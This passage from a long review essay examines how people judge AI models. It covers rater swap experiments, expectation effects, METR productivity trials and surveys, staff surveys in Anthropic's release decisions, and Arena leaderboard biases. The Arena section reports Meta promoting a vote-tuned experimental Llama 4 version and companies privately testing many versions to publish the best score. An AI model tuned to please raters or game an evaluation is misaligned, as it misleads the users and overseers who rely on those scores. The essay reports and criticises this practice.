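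Asking people to explain their choices seems less useful. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers choose between two AI answers and then justify the choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One person had chosen an explanation that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

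The raters may not have cared much about many of these choices. The texts were unfamiliar, and the raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close. Some of their explanations still fitted the answer they had really chosen, so they had not always forgotten it. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask users what they judge by. Nearly everyone in Itzhak and colleagues' survey named correctness, but they may have been wrong about how they judged.

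### Names and expectations

The museum's press officer will usually know which company made the model and may have read that it is the best one yet. A label can change how people rate the same text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated pieces of advice, some written by people and some by a language model. Each piece had a label naming a human or an AI as the writer, regardless of who had written it. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 on average, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. But advice from the model scored 4.05, against 3.46 for advice from people, so the real source made about twice as much difference as the label.

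*The human-authorship halo* (2025) also found a bias in favour of supposedly human work when people and 13 AI models judged literary style. Both experiments compare humans with AI rather than one AI model with another. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the labels ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that model judges changed their votes, but people may react differently.

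*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's expectations affect their opinion of a model. The study assigned each of 162 crowdworkers one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before using it, each person read a page with a model's name, release year and ability scores. A third of the participants read an accurate page about their assigned model, another third read about a stronger model, and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

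Before using the model, people whose description oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people whose description undersold it rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The people with the flattering description were using weaker models on average, so they should have given the lower ratings if experience alone had decided them. Regular chatbot users were no less affected by the description than other people.

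The quality of the finished work depended on the model, and the description did not affect it. The quality of people's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions changed with whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. Some of that link is expected because the same people reported both their expectations and their opinions. GPT-5 graded the work, so the quality measure is imperfect.

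Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings from users, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't support this for Arena, where the models are anonymous. The experiment applies much better to someone who tries a model soon after reading its launch announcement.

Low expectations may have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a powerful model and a smaller, energy-saving one. Those who picked the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and thought its quality was lower, which the researchers call a placebo effect. But because participants chose their own model, the groups may have differed in other ways.

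Raised expectations don't always last. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) told people that AI was supporting them while they tested a computer input device. They expected to do better, but they didn't, and they didn't rate the device more highly afterwards. The paper suggests that people already knew such devices too well for the claim to affect their judgement. People can also tell more easily whether a pointer hits its target than whether a job application is persuasive.

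### How large the bias is today

Most of these experiments can show that a feature caused a difference in ratings, because the researchers controlled that feature. Morabito's team assigned the descriptions at random, so the difference in expectations can't come from the kind of person who buys the newest model. Bharadwaj's team compared versions of the same original answer. Observing ordinary users could not separate the effects of these features from the effects of quality, since a model with a famous name may also be better and a confident answer may also be right.

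The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the bias is with current models. Hosking's team used models from 2023, and Wen's team used two seven-billion-parameter models, which were small even then. If newer models make fewer mistakes, raters have fewer to miss, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. The old percentages don't show which effect is larger.

Motivated users also differ from paid raters. The press officer knows the exhibition, will be blamed if a lender's name is misspelt and can spend an hour on the answer if necessary. Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Wen and colleagues paid their readers twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and the readers still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. But the readers had only three minutes and did not know the stories, and the experiment can't show how much extra time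 or prior knowledge would have helped. A stake in the result could also make a judge less fair, for example if the officer had persuaded the museum to pay for the model.

A bias also matters more when the models are closer in quality. In the advice experiment, accurate labels would have cut the language model's lead from 0.59 points to about 0.28, leaving it ahead. Two flagship models released in the same week may be much closer than that, so a name or a confident tone could decide which one people prefer.

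## Field trials and surveys: felt benefit against measured benefit

A rater has the answer on the screen, even without time to read all of it, but someone who reports that an AI model saved them an hour is making a comparison with work they never did. The museum's press officer may finish the exhibition texts in two hours with a model's help, but can only guess how long they would have taken without it.

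Even if this guess is wrong, the officer could still rank the models correctly, for example by overestimating the help from every model by the same amount. But people who distrust quick trials, as Goedecke does, tend to recommend trying models on real work instead. Someone who has used a tool for weeks on work they know well has about as good a basis for an impression as any user can. If such people can be wrong about whether the tool helped at all, long use does not make impressions reliable.

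### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

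Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers then recorded how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

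The developers described the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not save the easy ones for AI or make AI look productive by splitting one task into three. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and both counts can rise without anyone getting more done.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. METR also gave outside experts a detailed description of the study and offered them money for accurately predicting the result.

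| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 48. The measured result corresponds to 71 minutes.

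The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been trivial. There is stronger evidence that the developers overestimated the benefit, because even at the low end of the interval they were off by 22 percentage points.

They also wrote down the time for each task themselves, and their overall estimate at the end contradicted those records. Although they misjudged how AI affected the time they took, they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

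### How slower work can feel faster

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complex. The AI tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The tools also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Sixteen developers are too few to test any of these explanations properly, and the researchers call this part of the study speculative.

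The researchers also watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible.

Developers can rest while they wait for a model, whereas writing code takes continuous effort. This may explain why the work felt faster, although the trial did not test that. Some developers said AI made the work less tiring, and a person who finishes less tired could easily believe they finished sooner.

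People can also like a tool for reasons unrelated to time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only half an hour a week, and over 100 saved more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. These engineers may all be right about their own experience, but a colleague's warm recommendation is still poor evidence that a model will save anyone time.

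The mismatch can also go the other way. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on coding assistants, found that most reported effects on productivity were positive, while developers' assessments of the AI itself were often negative. The review also points out that survey questions that ask only about improvement can't distinguish harm from no effect. If people are asked whether they agree that AI makes them faster, those it slowed down and those who noticed no difference can only give the same answer, that they disagree.

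Some problems don't reach the person who forms the impression. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Likewise, the press officer could accurately report saving an hour on the captions, but the museum would be worse off if a colleague then spent two hours correcting lenders' names.

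### Why METR could not repeat the trial

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 models and developers who knew their code unusually well, so it does not measure the effect of current tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might already speed up developers on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even the developers they had tested.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects.

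| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on.

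A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to join. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer twenty. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made all of these problems worse.

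It had become hard to measure how long tasks took. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent did a task, and they found it difficult to say how much time the task had taken.

METR thinks these problems hide some of the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. That is plausible if their expectations were roughly right, but in the first trial developers expected AI, on average, to speed them up, and it slowed them down. METR's belief that developers were faster by early 2026 also relies on conversations with them. The refusals are better evidence than the conversations, since people gave up paid work to avoid going without AI. But some may have refused because working by hand had become unpleasant, whether or not it was slower.

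A newer design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could choose an easier one. The trial also compared two models, which is useful to someone choosing between them. But it was a pilot with a single task, and success was measured by the program's running time, which is much easier to compare than the quality of a press release.

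### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are far cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how much AI had changed their work. METR's survey relied on whoever chose to answer, as did Itzhak and colleagues' survey of people who vibe-test models. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though METR's own staff and contacts responded at a much higher rate.

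The survey asked separately about speed and value. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. A tenth of the week went 30 times as fast and the rest went at the usual speed, so the average speed-up is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

The academic could honestly report being almost four times as fast. But the academic would never have built the website without AI, and if the website matters little, the week was hardly more valuable than any other. Anthropic found a milder version of this among its own staff. Of the tasks they gave its coding tool, 8.6% were small fixes that they said they would normally have put off.

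The median respondent to METR's survey reported a threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in value, depending on the question. METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI a team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the respondent could have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to get roughly matching answers, but the answers didn't match, so the wording changed the result.

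Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was during the first trial, when developers believed they were faster but were actually slower. The survey covered other people doing other kinds of work, so the estimate could be correct, but it is also consistent with respondents making the same mistake as the developers.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers to account for it. They might instead have adjusted too much, or AI might help less with the work they do. Morabito and colleagues showed that a page describing a model changes people's opinion of it, and a well-known study of AI's disappointing effects could also change people's opinions. Without a measurement of the staff's work, nobody can tell whether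 their lower answers were more accurate.

METR then looked more closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their claims did not fit its sense of what AI agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed an increase in quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

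So METR confirmed none of the seven claims. But its researchers also made these checks by impression, and they belong to the group with the lowest estimates. Only the two cases with visible work offer much evidence, and METR might have missed valuable work that these people had not made public. Extreme answers are also the most likely to contain mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how far off the typical answer is.

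The early 2025 trial remains the only study METR knows of that collected both estimates and measurements from the same people on the same question. The two differed by about 40 points, but that gap can't serve as a standard correction for later surveys, because their tools, tasks and respondents are all different.

### Staff surveys in release decisions

Such estimates have influenced decisions about powerful models. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. One risk is that a model could do the work of AI researchers, which might make AI progress much faster and harder to control. Anthropic had automated tests for this ability, but by early 2026 most of them were saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure the ability's full extent.

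For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

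Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

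Anthropic did not contact the employees whose first answers implied a low risk. If some of them had misread the question too, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could move the result only toward lower risk. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. It also noted that staff could tell from the survey's title and introduction what the answers were for, and that the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

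With only 16 respondents, the count would be uncertain even if the survey had been flawless. If they had been a random sample of research staff, five out of 16 would be compatible with 14% to 56% of the whole staff. The respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity also ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated research. METR would probably have disagreed if the survey had been its only evidence.

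According to METR, Anthropic's next major survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, polled 130 people on Slack, compared with fewer than 20 in each of the surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Respondents reported an average fourfold productivity gain.

Ryan Greenblatt criticised this figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, mainly because nobody outside the company could tell what it meant. It could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the comparison that makes the academic's website look so impressive. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for the first meaning was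 about 1.55 times.

The difference matters because of what it implies for AI progress. Greenblatt assumes that about two thirds of progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs. Faster employees improve only the methods, and do so less than proportionally because they still have to share the same computers for experiments. If employees work $s$ times as fast, progress speeds up by a factor of about

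$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,s^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

For $s=4$ this gives about 1.75, close to the doubling that Anthropic treated as a dramatic acceleration. For $s=1.55$ it gives about 1.2. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, but by this formula a gain of 5.3 times would be enough. Greenblatt admits that the constants are uncertain and that other plausible values change the answer considerably.

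Greenblatt wants companies to keep surveying their staff. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so a careful survey may be among the best evidence available. He wants companies to publish the exact question, how long people spent on it and whether the company itself believes the answer. Anthropic later released more details of the Mythos survey. Greenblatt would also rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the different meanings of productivity than from a representative sample. That would reduce misunderstandings, but people who have long thought about a forecast may be attached to it.

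Anthropic based its decision that Mythos Preview fell below its threshold mainly on staff's extensive use of the model in their daily work, rather than on the poll. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic included examples of its shortcomings in the system card and also reported that early claims of large gains had not held up.

An employee's report that a model failed at part of a job is still a judgement from use, but it is more reliable than an estimate of time saved. The employee doesn't have to imagine what would have happened without the model, and other people can examine the failure. Staff cannot directly observe whether better instructions or software would have prevented it, and METR is especially sceptical of their guesses about models they have used only briefly.

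### Outside assessments in late 2026

Harder tests still left a need for such judgements. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, but the results could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and, in a more open-ended one, focus on the wrong measures of success.

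Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and cited METR's outside testing as consistent with this view. METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

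The later assessments were similar. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and asked both whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mostly on a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summaries, but METR approved the final text. An outside reviewer makes it harder for a company to interpret its own survey generously, but much of the information still comes from the company's employees.

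METR also carried out a much larger investigation, in which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks and analysis chosen, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

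This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the staff who reported a fourfold gain in spring had exaggerated. By Greenblatt's formula, progress at twice the old pace would mean that employees were working about 5.3 times as fast, if AI were the whole cause. But the range from 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to working 1.3 to almost 12 times as fast, which includes both Greenblatt's guess and the survey's average. The employees also had stronger models by October than in spring.

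Counting output doesn't settle how much AI helps either. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree. In the trial of early 2025, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code relative to their expected duration, yet took longer than tasks done without it.

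The remaining uncertainty affects decisions about whether models have crossed risk thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. He described the general procedure for such decisions as collecting a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he thought it usually led to good decisions.

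## What millions of public votes measure

Anthropic's employees know which model they are judging, and they work for the company that made it. On Arena, people vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. By February 2026, it had collected more than five million votes.

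### From votes to ratings

After comparing two models' answers to a prompt, a visitor can vote for one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a score. If model A's score is $\Delta$ points higher than model B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote between them is

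$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A program searches for the scores that make the actual votes most likely, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every score would not change any predictions.

A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Even a model 400 points behind should win one vote in eleven. Detecting a 20-point gap would take about 2,400 votes between the two models, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

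These percentages describe how often voters prefer a model, but not how strongly. A model that everyone found slightly better would win every vote, while one that was far better for half of the voters and slightly worse for the other half would only tie. The same votes can also produce different results under different ranking methods, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), which reports a comparison of four methods.

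A vote also covers the whole answer. Someone who submitted the museum's request to Arena would cast a single vote on all four parts, and the vote would not show which parts it was based on.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024, some rankings did not match people's experience. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, examined whether long answers and heavy formatting were winning votes. In *Does style matter?*, LMSYS describes the adjustment it made, called style control.

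For each vote, LMSYS measured the length of both answers and counted their headings, lists and passages in bold. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equally long (20/1,020, or 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33). LMSYS put the results on a common scale and added them to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which gave each feature a score, as it does each model. The score for length shows how much a longer answer helps whichever model wrote it, and the models' own scores reflect what length and formatting can't explain.

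Length had by far the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, which came next. The adjustment changed the overall ranking considerably:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The new ranking was closer to what Claude's users had been saying, so they may have noticed something that the raw votes didn't show. But the adjustment can also remove credit a model earned. An answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, which also makes it better, and LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis could not separate length from quality. In the experiments with rewritten answers, people mostly rejected padding, so long answers on Arena probably win partly because of what they contain.

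Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records later corrections. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it went back to unadjusted scores for its web-search ranking while it studied the question. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserted into ordinary chats, and found two more biases, which it now adjusts for. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

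### Llama 4 Maverick

Style control can correct only for the features it measures. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it heavily promoted the second-place Arena rank of an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the prompts and answers. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell from second to fifth place when Arena applied style control, and the version Meta had released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later.

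Maverick therefore dropped three places with the adjustment, compared with thirty when the released version replaced the experimental one. Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores. Meta also said that the services running the new model still had technical problems, which may have hurt the released version. Even so, most of the experimental version's appeal probably came from something other than length, headings, lists and bold text, the four features in the 2024 adjustment. It could have been the emoticons or a friendlier tone.

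In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and promised to update its own policies. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company can get a ranking for a model that is so far available only on Arena if it confirms in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it has retested it.

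### Private tests and published scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta models on Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release, which gave Meta many versions to choose from. They examined two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of their models to voters less often than its commercial rivals.

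Singh and colleagues mainly object that a company could test many versions under anonymous labels, see all the scores and publish only the best. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. They illustrated this with a simulation in which the best of many versions gained more than 100 points.

Arena rejected that figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulation drew random numbers around 1,200 with a spread the researchers chose, and the size of the gain depended entirely on that spread. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* reports a simulation with identical models in which the effect was about a tenth as large. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and said it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

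A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. After 3,000 votes, the typical random error in a score is about 6 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of a model, the luckiest copy would on average score about 12 points too high. A model with a 12-point lead over another wins fewer than 52% of the votes between them.

But a company that tests 27 versions presumably makes them different. If their true scores had a typical spread of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average version, and more votes would not remove that advantage. Arena considers this a good thing because the site has helped the company find its best model. That argument assumes the version that wins the most votes is also the most useful, which Maverick gives us reason to doubt.

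Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies received more data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To test whether such data helps, they trained a model on increasing amounts of it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge in place of voters. The result shows that a model can learn to do better on the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write, but not how much the same training would raise its score on Arena.

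Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Arena complained that the paper put open models' share at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper reports that 61.4% of the data went to proprietary models, which leaves 38.6% for open models of all kinds, close to Arena's figure.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. Arena pointed to a policy LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier that let companies test unreleased models anonymously. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every company could test several versions, so the old policy had apparently left this unclear. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested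 privately before doing so for their study.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It weights votes to make up for showing some models more often than others, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. It has not adopted the researchers' first recommendation, which was to publish every private score permanently. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version they don't like.

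LMArena has its own commercial interest in these rules because, since September 2025, it has sold evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A model's first place can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 votes from Arena, removing two (0.003%) was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of the leader, GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model.

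The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores, because testing every combination of votes would have taken far too long. This method can miss fragile rankings, but any change of leader it finds is real.

In the two votes they removed, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an unexpected loss lowers a score more than a loss to an equally strong model. The voters may have made mistakes, or the weaker models may have given better answers in those cases.

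The researchers chose the two votes because removing them changed which model ranked first. Removing two at random would rarely change anything. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The two-vote result shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. Readers would have learned almost nothing from a headline about which model came first.

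MT-bench, an older test with 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and better questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compared only six models, which may also have been further apart in ability.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning those whose error bars lie entirely above its own. If two models' ranges overlap, Arena treats them as tied, but a reader who looks only at the order will still see one ahead of the other.

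Votes can also be rigged, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred false votes out of 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking.

### Voters who became harder to please

Honest voters' expectations can change as well. Users often complain that a model has become worse since its release, and sometimes they are right, because companies alter the models behind their products. But a user whose expectations have risen will make the same complaint about a model that hasn't changed.

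To tell these explanations apart, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period without knowing which models they are. Arena had collected such judgements without planning to. Many of its models were fixed, either because the maker had promised not to alter a dated release or because anyone could download the weights. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes between pairs of such models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

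They compared each pair of models only with itself at other times. For example, if voters marked both answers from Claude 2.0 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as bad more often in 2024 than in 2023, the arrival of other models on the site could not have directly caused the increase, because neither model was new.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, which is fast for a share that averaged 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The speed is less certain than the direction, because voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024 and most pairs were on the site for only a few months. Among the few pairs that voters judged for at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 points a month.

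This change does not show in the figures for the whole site. Voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that an average model from the end would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the beginning. Voters' standards appear to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Its share had fallen earlier, though, in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.

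Chen and colleagues then looked for other explanations by repeating the analysis on different groups of votes:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on fixed pairs | 1.71 points |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| All votes, compared only between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
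| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise also appears in models whose answers stayed the same length. This makes it less likely that companies caused it by quietly changing how they ran the fixed versions, since that would probably have changed answer length too. Changes to the voting page don't explain the rise either. The same voters became harsher, so it didn't come only from enthusiasts leaving and sceptics arriving, although a "voter" here is an internet address, which several people in an office might share.

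The newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they can't have learned this from voting on Arena. They probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison also didn't make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

Harder prompts remain the most serious alternative explanation. As people learn what AI can do, they may ask for more, which would make an old model fail more often. The researchers adjusted for the language, subject and estimated difficulty of each prompt, and the rise hardly changed. But their data did not include the prompts, so they could not compare votes on identical questions. When they looked only at prompts that many people had submitted, the estimate was 1.61 points a month, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

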